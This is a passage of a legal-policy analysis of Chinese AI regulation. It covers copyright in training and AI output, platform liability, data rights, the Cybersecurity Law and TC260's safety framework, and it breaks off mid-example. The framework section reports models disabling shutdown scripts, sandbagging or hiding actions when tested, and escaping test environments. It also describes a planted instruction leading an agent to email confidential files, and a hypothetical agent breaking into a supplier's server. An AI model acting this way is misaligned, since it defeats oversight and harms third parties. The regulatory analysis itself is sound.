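To train a model, a developer copies works into a dataset, sets the model's weights at random, and adjusts them until they reflect patterns in the works, according to *从技术本位到利益平衡* (Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin, 2025). Copyright does not cover general patterns of language or drawing, but it gives owners the right to control copying. In *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), three lawyers at Han Kun, think courts are very likely to find that loading and storing works for training infringes that right. A developer therefore needs permission or an exception.

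Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists 12 exceptions. Three come close to training, but none fits it well:

- People may use a published work for their own study, research or enjoyment. A company that trains a commercial model is not an individual studying.
- Writers may quote a work to discuss it or illustrate a point. A developer copies whole works and usually discusses none of them.
- Teachers and researchers may make a small number of copies for teaching or scientific research. A training set can contain millions of works.

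Even where an exception applies, the user normally has to name the author and the work, and must not interfere with the work's normal use or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The law has no exception for text and data mining (the use of software to analyse large collections of works). Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) says this makes AI training legally riskier. The thirteenth exception covers "other circumstances" provided for in a law or administrative regulation, but neither the legislature nor the State Council has used it to permit AI training.

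The 2023 measures on generative AI tell providers not to infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but do not explain when training infringes. The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily that because the measures are a ministry rule, a court can use them to judge how careful a developer should have been, but not as the direct basis for finding infringement. Some publishers now print a notice in their books forbidding AI training. The notice may help show that a developer knew the owner objected, but it cannot override an exception in the law.

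### The arguments for developers and rights holders

Zhou Jiahai and Si Yanli, two of the court's officials, helped write a commentary on the Opinions that records both sides of the drafters' dispute, according to 第一财经. Supporters of free training compared it with human learning, in which a novelist can read a thousand novels without paying for what they learn. They said training does not usually reproduce a particular work or interfere with its sale. They also argued that the owners are so numerous and scattered that negotiating with each one would be very expensive for developers and would hold back AI in China.

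Their opponents answered that a model can sometimes reproduce a work from its training data, or generate something that competes with it. A model that has learned from a thousand novels can write new ones for thousands of customers at once, which no human reader can do. They also thought a single rule would be too crude, since a university's research project and a commercial image generator affect authors differently. Finally, they said that the existing exceptions do not cover training, whether or not it should be allowed.

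The opponents have the better argument on the text of the law alone, but the policy question is harder. Licensing is possible where a few companies own a lot of material. *大模型“吃”了全网的语料* (科创板日报, 2026) cites reports from August 2026 that Apple planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on news content and pay publishers when Siri used their articles. But few developers have Apple's money, and no comparable deal could cover everyone who has posted on a forum. A strict licensing rule would favour large developers and large publishers, while a complete exemption would leave authors with nothing even when a model competes with them directly.

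Several Chinese scholars have proposed something in between. Li An, in *机器学习的版权规则*, would grade the rules by what a model learns:

| Type of training | Li's proposed rule |
|---|---|
| The model does not learn from creative expression | No infringement |
| It learns common styles from many authors | Allowed, unless the owner has opted out |
| It imitates a particular author | Infringement without permission |
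| It serves scientific research | Allowed |

Li would also make developers disclose copyright information about their training data, because authors could otherwise hardly tell whether developers had respected their opt-out. Zhang and Wang would instead have courts weigh the type of work, the stage of training, the model's final purpose and the safeguards against infringing output. Their approach is more flexible, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they were breaking the law. In *人工智能训练数据版权侵权风险规制*, Ma Yide and Wang Ting (2025) also want clearer exceptions and more detailed transparency duties, though they warn that EU rules would need adapting to Chinese conditions.

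### What courts have said about training

The best-known cases concern LoRA models, small add-ons that adjust an image generator. A user can make one from a few dozen pictures of a character so that the generator draws that character reliably.

In December 2024 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled on a platform where users had made generative AI models of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court favoured a lenient standard for data input and training and a stricter one for output and its use, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. CMS calls it China's first judgment that training a generative model is fair use.

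That description probably goes too far. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that the platform lost the case because it should have known about its users' "infringing LoRA model training activities". A court that regarded all training as fair use could hardly have called this training infringing. The lenient standard therefore seems to apply to training in general, and it did not protect people who trained a model to copy one character.

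A Shanghai court ruled similarly in November 2025. A user named Li, acting for commercial purposes, had trained and published LoRA models of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the Jinshan District People's Court held that Li had infringed the owner's rights by copying the character's original expression when collecting material, training the model, and publishing and using it. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported in May that a higher court had upheld the ruling.

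Both rulings fit Li An's distinction between learning from many authors and imitating one. In both cases, users had built small models around a single character, so the rulings do not settle whether a company such as DeepSeek or Alibaba may train a general model on millions of books.

### Who owns what an AI produces?

On 24 February 2023 a man surnamed Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a photorealistic close-up of a young woman at dusk. He posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu two days later. In March a blogger surnamed Liu cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article, and Li sued.

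The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li in November 2023. Its reasoning, summarised in the court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), had three steps:

1. The picture was an "intellectual achievement", because Li had chosen the model, written prompts for what to include and what to leave out, and set the parameters.
2. It was original. Li had made aesthetic choices as he adjusted the picture, and a demonstration in court confirmed that changing individual prompts or parameters produced a different image.
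3. Li was the author. Under the Copyright Law only a person or an organisation can be one, so the model could not be.

The court also ruled that the AI tool's developer was not the author, according to Global Legal Post's *Artificial Intelligence Law Guide* (2024). Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about 70 US dollars.

The court compared a person using a model to a photographer with a camera, because a model has no will of its own. This was its answer to a critic who could object that Li gave instructions and the machine made the picture, just as someone who describes a scene to a painter does not usually become the painting's author. The comparison works best for someone who makes many adjustments and poorly for someone who types a single line and accepts the first result.

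Later rulings have depended on this difference. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused to protect AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. The plaintiff could not reproduce how she had made them, and the court did not find enough original human input in her prompts. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a picture of a cat-shaped pendant because the plaintiff had no original records of the creative process, only a simulation made afterwards. Anyone who hopes to protect AI-generated work in China therefore has reason to keep the prompts, settings and rejected drafts.

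Copying protected AI work can be a crime. A Guangzhou court sentenced two people for recording and reselling more than 1,700 AI-created short dramas, in China's first criminal verdict of this kind, according to Rouse's *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (2026). Protection again depended on significant human effort. A drama usually offers more evidence of that effort than a single picture, because someone has to choose and arrange many scenes.

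None of these rulings binds other courts. The Beijing court published Li's case as the first of eight "typical" AI cases, but the Supreme People's Court endorsed only the second and eighth, according to National Law Review. On 1 November 2025, the specialised internet courts in Beijing, Guangzhou and Hangzhou stopped hearing ordinary disputes over copyright in works published online, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction*. More of these cases will therefore go to courts with less experience of AI, which may make rulings less consistent.

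### When is an AI service liable for infringing output?

Three cases on well-known characters show what courts expect of a platform.

| Case | Who trained the model | Who was liable |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraman, Guangzhou, February 2024 | An outside supplier | The platform |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou, appeal ruling of December 2024 | Users, with the platform's tools | The platform, for contributing to users' infringement |
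| Medusa, Shanghai, November 2025, upheld in 2026 | A user, with the platform's tools | The user only |

In a judgment dated 8 February 2024 (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*), the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a website with a chatbot and an image generator had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. If a user typed a request containing "Ultraman", the site generated a recognisable picture of the character. The court also found that the site's operator had failed to take reasonable care, which would have included giving copyright owners a way to complain, warning users about infringement, and prominently labelling AI-generated pictures.

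The court awarded only 10,000 yuan, partly because it did not want to overburden a young industry. It also refused to order the site to delete Ultraman from the training data. The defendant had not trained the model, as Linklaters' *China first AI output copyright infringement case* points out, so it had no training data to delete. That is a simpler explanation than the one in Mondaq's *Copyright Infringement Risks and Judicial Practices*, which takes the refusal as a sign that Chinese judges lean towards developers.

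The Hangzhou platform, Tentacle AI, offered image generation and let users train their own models. Users could download and share Ultraman pictures and models, according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*. The platform had not made the Ultraman models, so the court treated it as a contributor to its users' infringement. Ultraman is famous, so the platform should have noticed the models and taken effective steps to stop the infringement. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan.

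In the Medusa case, by contrast, the court cleared the platform. It had a complaints system and copyright clauses in its user agreement, and there was no evidence that it was at fault. The platform in the Hangzhou case offered similar tools, but the outcomes differed largely because of what each platform should have known and what it had done about it. Judges have a good deal of discretion in deciding this, so a platform can't be sure that a complaints system and a standard user agreement will be enough for a character as famous as Ultraman.

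These awards are small, but developers could owe far more. The Copyright Law lets a court award up to 5 million yuan for each infringement when it cannot work out the actual loss. Even at the Guangzhou rate of 10,000 yuan per work, successful claims over 100,000 works would cost a developer 1 billion yuan.

The Supreme People's Court has now given judges a common list of factors to consider: the type of service, normal practice in the industry, the source of the training data, each party's part in producing the content, any preventive measures, and who profited. The defendant cannot escape liability simply because an AI generated the content. If developers and suppliers of free open-source code have publicly explained what a module does and its security risks, courts may excuse them when someone else uses it to infringe.

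The Opinions also change who has to prove what. Suppose a novelist finds that the Chengdu company's chatbot has produced a chapter very close to one of her own. She first has to show that the chatbot generated the text and that it is substantially similar to hers. If the company denies infringement, it has to provide evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works, Judge Li Jian told China Youth Daily and other media. This is sensible because only the company has that evidence, but a developer with poor records could lose a case it might otherwise have won.

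The rule is much less useful to a novelist if a company copied her book for training but the text never appears in the output. She has no similar output to show the court, and the Opinions do not require the company to tell her that it used her book.

### Who holds rights in data?

Copyright protects much valuable data, such as a factory's temperature readings, only if someone has selected or arranged it in an original way. Article 127 of the Civil Code leaves the protection of data to other laws, and no law has yet created a general property right in data.

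Policy has gone further than the statutes. In December 2022, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a document known as the "Data Twenty Measures". Instead of asking who owns data, it separates three rights:

| Right | What it allows | Example for a factory's machine readings |
|---|---|---|
| To hold data | Keep it and control access to it | The factory stores the readings |
| To process and use data | Analyse it or train a model on it | The machine's maker uses them to predict faults |
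| To trade data products | Sell or license what someone has made from the data | A data company sells a cleaned dataset to AI developers |

Separating the three rights makes sense because the factory and the machine's maker can both use the same readings without interfering with each other. It also avoids a dispute over whether the factory, the maker or the worker who ran the machine owns the data. But the document is a policy and cannot by itself give the factory a right to sue a stranger who copies the readings. In practice, the rights depend mostly on contracts, which bind only the people who sign them.

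Courts have applied unfair competition law to companies that have no contract with the data holder. The version of the law in force since October 2025 forbids companies to obtain or use another company's lawfully held data by fraud, coercion or getting around technical protections, if this harms the holder and disrupts competition. The Han Kun lawyers say that large-scale scraping may also be unfair competition when the scraper's service effectively replaces the original.

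Under the Opinions, judges should protect lawfully obtained data, whether a developer collected it, created it from other data, bought it or licensed it. They should apply copyright law to datasets that qualify as works. People's Daily Online gave the example of a company that spent almost three years collecting speech recordings, then found part of its dataset on another company's website, where registered users could download it.

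The example closely resembles *Datatang v. Yinmu*, which the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided in 2024. The recordings did not qualify for copyright, and Datatang could not rely on trade secrecy because it had already released that part of the dataset publicly. Datatang still won about 100,000 yuan under unfair competition law, because Yinmu had ignored the terms of the open licence and taken advantage of Datatang's investment.

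Datatang had also registered its dataset. In several pilot regions, a company can describe a dataset to the local intellectual property office, explain where it came from, and receive a certificate. The court accepted the certificate as initial evidence that Datatang held the data and had collected it lawfully, though the other side could still have disproved this. Registration does not create ownership. It helps most when a company needs to show someone, such as a buyer or a bank, that it had a particular dataset on a particular date.

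Demand for clearer rules is growing. Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, 25.6% more than the year before, according to *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026). A stronger property right would encourage companies to collect and sell data, because they could stop others from copying it. But developers reasonably object that copyright deliberately leaves facts free for everyone, and that an exclusive right in data could let the first company to record some facts charge everyone else for using them. A right that prevented copying but let others independently collect and use the same facts would meet much of this objection.

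### Patents, trade secrets and chip layouts

A developer who wants to protect a method rather than a dataset can apply for a patent. In its trial guidelines of December 2024 (*人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）*), China's patent office sorts AI-related patent applications into four types: algorithms or models themselves, uses of those algorithms or models, inventions made with AI's help, and inventions generated by AI.

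Under the Opinions, an AI invention qualifies as patentable subject matter if it uses technical means that follow the laws of nature to solve a technical problem and achieve a technical effect. A mathematical formula alone would fail this test, but a method that uses it to detect cracks in a turbine blade could pass. The application must also explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, which can be difficult when the developer does not fully understand how the model works.

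Only a human can be the inventor on a patent. A person who uses AI qualifies if they make a creative contribution to the invention's essential features. An invention cannot be patented if no human contributed substantially to it. As AI does more research alone, companies may be tempted to exaggerate their employees' part in it, or they could keep the results secret.

New trade-secret rules took effect on 1 June 2026, the first update since 1998. They name data, algorithms, computer programs and code as types of information that can be trade secrets, according to Euronews' *New trade secret rules* (2026). The information must also have commercial value and be unknown to the public, and the owner must have kept it confidential, for instance through access controls and logs of who copied it. Only some algorithms meet these conditions, so Euronews' statement that algorithms now count as trade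 secrets is too broad. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't claim them as a trade secret, though it may still protect an unpublished training dataset.

The market regulator can fine offenders up to 5 million yuan, because the unfair competition law already provides for fines of this size.

Developers have good commercial reasons to hide what is in their training data, because competitors could copy a successful mix. But authors need to know what the data contains to enforce their rights. A court can limit the harm that disclosure does to developers by letting only the judge, lawyers and experts see the records of training data.

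China's current regulations on circuit layouts, which date from 2001, separately protect the three-dimensional arrangement of a chip's parts. Designers must register a layout to protect it. Protection normally lasts ten years, but competitors may study the layout and use what they learn to create an original one. The planned revision of these regulations matters to companies that design AI chips but has almost nothing to do with copyright or data.

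### What an AI law could settle

Copyright rules seem likely to cover AI training. Zeng Lin expects this to happen through a revision of the Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases. According to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), the Supreme People's Court plans to start with reference cases and answers to lower courts' questions, and to set a formal rule once it has more experience.

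The State Council could act sooner, because Article 24 of the Copyright Law allows exceptions in administrative regulations. It could add one for AI training when it revises the law's implementing regulations, but that revision is still in preparation, and no official has said that it will cover AI. An AI law could add the same exception, and some scholars' draft AI laws have clauses on copyright. But the legislature would have to settle a dispute that the country's top judges have just put off, and this could delay the rest of the law.

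Ownership of AI output is less certain. The national five-year plan calls for exploring rules on who owns it, in the same passage that calls for better AI laws. The intellectual property plan for 2026 to 2030 includes refining protection for algorithms and AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster IP protection in emerging fields including AI* (2026). The Supreme People's Court's plan for the same years covers the legal status of AI output and the use of training material, National Law Review reported in April 2026. The court left both out of its Opinions five months later, so these plans are weak evidence of when a rule will arrive.

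The plans do not clearly favour developers either. The State Council wants copyright industries, such as publishing, film and games, to produce 7.53% of GDP by 2030, and it also wants stronger protection for AI technology. China Daily's *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026) describes a shift towards protecting algorithms and datasets from the start of research. It reports that patents in AI, the internet, cloud computing and big data already make up 16.5% of China's valid invention patents.

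An AI law would be better suited to duties that the Copyright Law does not cover. It could require developers to publish a summary of their training sources, give authors a standard way to opt out, and divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and the one that offers it to the public. Novelists whose books are used for training would gain most from the summary, since at present they may never find out. Developers could accept a summary more easily than a full list, which would reveal trade secrets and might be impossible to compile for billions of web pages.

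A true property right in data would probably need a law too, because it would be part of the "basic civil system". A separate data law or an amendment to the Civil Code would make more sense than the AI law, since factories, hospitals and banks trade data for many purposes besides AI. Meanwhile, the National Data Administration's draft opinions of November 2026 can encourage companies to write the three rights into their contracts, but they cannot make those rights binding on anyone outside the contract.

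## Cybersecurity: the first national statute with an article on AI

China's Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016, requires companies to protect their servers, including those that hold datasets and AI models, from break-ins and theft. The law's first amendment, which has 14 articles, took effect on 1 January 2026, raising fines and adding an article on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

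The law's main duties fall on "network operators". CSET's English translation of the amended text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), defines these as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. A network is, roughly, any system of computers that collects, stores, sends or processes information. A chatbot company is therefore a network operator, and so is a laboratory that trains a model only for its own research. This means the law applies more widely than the CAC's filing rules, which mostly cover services for the public. But its duties mainly concern keeping attackers out, and they do not settle what a model may do once it is running.

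### Graded protection and incident reports

Every network operator must follow the graded protection system, which sets stricter security requirements for networks where a successful attack would do more harm. CSET's translators describe five ranks:

| Rank | Harm from a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to individuals or organisations only |
| 2 | Severe harm to individuals or organisations, or a threat to social order and the public interest |
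| 3 | A severe threat to social order and the public interest, or a threat to national security |
| 4 | An exceptionally severe threat to social order and the public interest, or a severe threat to national security |
| 5 | An exceptionally severe threat to national security |

Article 23 requires operators of every rank to name the people responsible for security, defend against viruses and intrusions, and keep network logs for at least six months. They must also sort their data into categories, back up important data and use encryption. The chatbot company in Chengdu, which stores the conversations of 640,000 users, would probably be in rank 2 or 3, depending on how much officials thought a leak could disturb social order.

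Operators also need an emergency plan. When an incident endangers the network, they must activate the plan, limit the damage and report to the authorities.

Providers of network products and services must also fix any flaw immediately, tell users and report it, even if nobody has exploited it yet. If a bug let one user of the chatbot read another's conversations, the company would clearly have to do all of this. Its duty is less clear if someone finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The law defines cybersecurity mainly as keeping networks stable and data intact, secret and available, and a jailbreak may affect none of these. But the definition also mentions "illegal use" of networks, so a regulator could argue that some jailbreaks count as flaws.

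### Critical infrastructure and the products it buys

The law adds duties for critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure, or a leak of their data, could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. It names telecommunications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and online government as examples, and leaves the exact scope to the State Council. Operators of these systems must:

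- set up a dedicated security team and check the backgrounds of staff in key posts
- train staff, keep backups for disasters and practise their emergency plans
- test their networks at least once a year and send the results to the authorities
- store personal information and important data in mainland China, unless an export passes the CAC's security assessment.

An AI company is more likely to be affected by these rules as a supplier than as an operator. A power company that buys an AI system to help balance the grid, for example, must sign a security and confidentiality agreement with the developer. If the purchase may affect national security, it must also go through a security review by the CAC and other agencies. In May 2023 the CAC announced that products from the US memory-chip maker Micron had failed such a review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

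The buyer pays a fine of one to ten times the purchase price for using a product that failed or skipped a required review. A power company could therefore face a heavy fine over a server hall but only a light one over a cheap AI subscription.

"Key network equipment" and specialised security products, such as routers and firewalls, also need a certificate or a passed security test before anyone may sell them. The CAC and other agencies list these products in catalogues. A language model is ordinarily neither, so its developer can release it without a certificate under this law. The rule could still be a useful template for an AI law, because it combines a defined list of products, a test by a qualified institution and a penalty for sellers who skip the test. Lawmakers could require the same for the most capable models, though no official has proposed this.

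### What Article 20 promises

The new article on AI came partly from the AI regulator, the CAC. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the law's main drafters as the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that is in practice the same organisation as the CAC. The Standing Committee passed the amendment at its second reading, on 28 October 2025.

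Article 20 has two paragraphs. The first five commitments below come from the first paragraph and the last from the second.

| What the state promises | What this means in practice |
|---|---|
| Support basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms | Officials can cite it when they fund research, but no company has a right to money |
| Build infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power | It backs existing policies on public data and the national computing network |
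| Improve ethical norms for AI | The detailed duties are in the ministry measures on ethics review of March 2026 |
| Strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision | Regulators should do more, but the article sets no test or deadline |
| Promote the use and healthy development of AI | This is a general aim |
| Support new ways of managing cybersecurity, including the use of AI for protection | Operators may use AI to defend their networks but do not have to |

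Article 20 is almost entirely a statement of policy. The subject of both its paragraphs is "the state", and neither orders a developer to do anything. Article 23, by contrast, lists duties that network operators "shall" perform. The clause on risk monitoring in Article 20 comes closest to creating an obligation, but that obligation falls on the government. The clause does not specify which agency is responsible, which systems to monitor or what should happen if an assessment finds a serious danger.

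The AI article may still have some legal use. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that it puts into statute an approach previously scattered across ministry rules on deep synthesis and generative AI. His newspaper article appears in English in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. The CAC might therefore cite the clause on security supervision as the higher legal basis it needs for a future rule requiring developers to test their models.

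A company could reasonably object that the state's promise to supervise AI does not set out any duties for private developers. Even if this objection failed, Article 20 would not help the CAC's rule set a large fine. None of the law's penalty articles refers to Article 20, so a penalty based on it alone would still be subject to the low cap on fines in ministry rules.

### Which of the higher fines can reach an AI provider

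The amendment raised fines for breaching duties already in the law. Under the original text, an ordinary network operator that neglected basic security faced a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, and an operator of critical infrastructure at most 1 million. In the worst cases, both now face fines of up to 10 million yuan (about 1.5 million US dollars).

| Breach | Can it reach an AI provider? | Usual maximum | Maximum in the worst cases |
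|---|---|---|---|
| Neglecting basic security or incident response | Yes | 500,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Installing malicious programs, or failing to fix or report flaws | Yes | 500,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Failing to stop prohibited information that users publish | Yes, if users can publish or share content | 2 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Neglecting the extra duties for critical infrastructure | Only if it operates such infrastructure | 1 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
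| Selling listed equipment without a certificate or test | Only if it sells such equipment | Five times the illegal income, or 100,000 yuan if that income is small | Loss of the business licence as well |
| Using products that failed or skipped a security review | Only if it operates critical infrastructure | Ten times the purchase price | Ten times the purchase price |
| Hacking, or supplying tools specifically for it | Yes | 1 million yuan | Up to 15 days' detention for individuals as well |

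The first two breaches also carry a middle level of fines, from 500,000 to 2 million yuan, for severe consequences such as a large data leak. The law's example of an "exceptionally severe" consequence is critical infrastructure losing its main functions. A chatbot company that leaked its users' conversations would therefore be more likely to pay 2 million yuan than 10 million under this law, and the penalties for misusing personal information would probably worry it more. The managers responsible can also be fined personally, up to 1 million yuan in the worst cases. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that regulators can reduce or waive penalties for minor or first-time violations.

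The same firm points out that the law's provision on foreign activity is now broader. Chinese authorities could previously use it against foreign organisations only for endangering critical infrastructure. They can now act against any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, and may freeze assets if the consequences are severe. A foreign developer might come under this provision if it used its model to attack a Chinese company, but not just because the model was powerful.

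### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official account of severe AI risks is in a separate document with no legal force, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes national cybersecurity standards, published the first version in 2024 and has revised it every September since. The 2025 version introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

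TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the drafting, and its data and technology centre took part, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. The text is therefore a fairly good guide to the regulator's concerns, though it is not binding.

**Loss of control.** TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may not be able to predict or control how fast or in what direction it develops. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. The framework also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

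TC260 describes three kinds of behaviour that the industry has reported. Some models changed or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 does not name the models in this passage, which makes the cases hard to check, but it sensibly concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. This is a problem for China's filing system, which depends on such tests.

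The concern predates version 3.0. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (October 2025), Sheehan and Singer saw signs in a new Chinese standards roadmap of growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

**Open models.** Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and change them. TC260 warns that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. This makes the Cybersecurity Law's duty to fix flaws hard to meet, because a developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to audit their safety rules. A state television interviewer said that version 3.0 prohibits certain acts when people download and use open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The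 framework is only guidance, so such a prohibition carries no penalty of its own.

Version 3.0 treats agents as a separate source of risk and has an appendix on managing them. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its instructions, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false information in its memory and act on it later. These faults can combine. For example, if someone plants a false instruction in a document, an agent that reads it and has access to a company's email could send confidential files to a stranger.

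TC260 also expects AI to change cybersecurity. Attackers need less skill because they can instruct a model in ordinary language, and defences that rely on known patterns may fail against attacks that adapt. An agent may also attack another system without being instructed to while carrying out a legitimate task. TC260 considers this risk greater when an agent can access the network and run programs but is poorly isolated and monitored.

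The data laws leave open whether a trained model can contain personal information. The framework supports the view that it can, though a court would not have to agree. In it, TC260 describes sensitive information from training data as hidden in a model's parameters, and says it can leak from them.

### From guidance to standards

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. In the excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen also says companies can win users' trust by following it. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot may feel real pressure to follow the framework, but the pressure is probably much weaker for a laboratory that never offers its model to the public.

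Without good tests, it is also hard to follow guidance or check that others have followed it. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Both comments appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

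Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July, partly in response to data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The life-cycle safety standards that the NDRC promised in November are the next step.

It is not yet clear whether these standards will be mandatory. If they are, they could bind AI services without an AI law, because Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law already requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards. But the law lists no fine for breaking such a standard unless the provider has also committed another violation, such as leaving a flaw unfixed. Regulators would need another law to punish a developer whose only violation was breaking the standard.

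### Does Article 20 make an AI law less necessary?

When the amendment passed, Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described it as part of a shift towards more sector-specific regulation. This was a natural reading at the time, since the State Council had just dropped the draft AI law from its yearly plan. Adding AI to an existing statute can also be quick. The amendment needed only two readings, while the AI law has yet to reach its first. Lawmakers could add testing duties to the Cybersecurity Law in the same way, which would give companies one fewer law to learn.

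This is a reasonable argument for amending old laws, but Article 20 covers very little of what an AI law might. The government also seems to think it is not enough, since the State Council promised comprehensive AI legislation four months after the article took effect.

The law, including Article 20, does not require anyone to test a model before release. The CAC's filing tests partly serve this purpose, but they mostly check the output of public chatbots.

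The law also sets no special duties for developers of the strongest models. Graded protection depends on the harm that an attack on a network could do, so a laboratory may have to guard a powerful model's weights more carefully, but it does not have to find out whether the model can plan a cyberattack. The laboratory would probably have to report an incident if the model broke out of a test and into another company's server. It could keep the result to itself if the model only hid its abilities during the test, because no network would have been harmed.

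On liability, Article 75 provides only that people who harm others by breaking the law bear civil liability "in accordance with law". Suppose a customer asks the Chengdu company's new agent to find the cheapest supplier of a machine part. The agent finds a password online, uses it to enter a supplier's private server and copies the price list. Article 29 forbids individuals and organisations to intrude into others' networks, but the agent is neither. The customer asked for something lawful, and the company did not know what the agent was doing. Police could argue that the company committed the intrusion because it ran the agent. The article also bans helping a hacker, but that ban would be harder to use because it applies only to those who know about the attack.

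The supplier could sue under general civil law, but would have to work out whether the customer, the company or the developer of the underlying model was at fault. An AI law could instead make the company that runs an agent pay for such damage unless it had limited the agent's permissions and monitored what it did. That would give companies a strong reason to take the precautions TC260 can only recommend. The law would also need a rule for customers who deliberately switch off those limits.

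## Supply-chain security: chips, technology exports and foreign deals

Supply-chain security concerns the risk that a developer loses access to something it needs, such as chips, the tools for making them, or another company's software and models. This differs from the Cybersecurity Law's focus on network attacks. The State Council has not said what the term covers for AI. Several related rules are also meant to stop valuable technology from leaving China.

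Foreign governments have given Chinese officials good reason to worry about access to foreign technology and markets. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 1 August 2026, Japan tightened controls on equipment for packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into a working unit. According to a trade digest from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, a Japanese licence usually takes three to six months, and industry estimates suggest that officials reject about 70–80% of applications. The digest also reports that US regulators are considering a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, which carry data between machines in AI data centres.

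China has at least six instruments in this area, each with its own trigger.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides | Strongest measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain regulations, April 2026 | A foreign government or company disrupts supply to China | The State Council and its departments, with the commerce ministry investigating | Bans on trade, investment and dealings with Chinese companies |
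| Technology export catalogue | Someone transfers listed technology abroad | Commerce authorities | Ban, or refusal of a licence |
| Dual-use export controls | Someone exports listed goods or technology with both civilian and military uses | Commerce ministry | Ban, or refusal of a licence |
| Foreign-investment security review, 2021 | A foreign investor gains control of a business in a sensitive sector | NDRC and commerce ministry | Ban on the deal, or an order to undo it |
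| Outward-investment rules, July 2026 | A Chinese company or resident invests abroad, or sells a foreign asset in a way that may affect national security | NDRC and commerce ministry | Forced sale of assets and a ban on investing abroad for up to three years |
| Exit rules, September 2026 | A Chinese citizen breaks export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | Commerce ministry and other departments | Ban on leaving China, with no maximum length |

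### The supply-chain regulations

Premier Li Qiang signed the Regulations on the Security of Industrial and Supply Chains on 31 March 2026. The government published them on 7 April, and they are in force. The State Council's work plan, released in May, still listed them as a project for the year.

Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* includes an English translation of all 18 articles of the regulations. The first group of powers deals with preparation: government departments must draw up a list of critical sectors, monitor their supplies of materials, technology and equipment, and build up reserves. In an emergency, the State Council can release reserves and organise production and transport, and companies must cooperate. It is unclear whether AI chips or computing capacity are on the list. If they are, officials could presumably send scarce chips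 to the users they consider most important, which none of the government's computing plans clearly allows.

The second group of powers is for retaliation. Article 14 covers foreign governments and international organisations that discriminate against China. Article 15 covers foreign companies and individuals that break off normal business with Chinese partners or discriminate against them, if this seriously harms or threatens China's supply chains. On 24 June, the commerce ministry issued detailed procedures for investigating both, according to Akin's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026).

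Suppose an American company stops updating its chip-design software for a Chinese maker of AI chips, because a new US rule forbids it. The case could go as follows:

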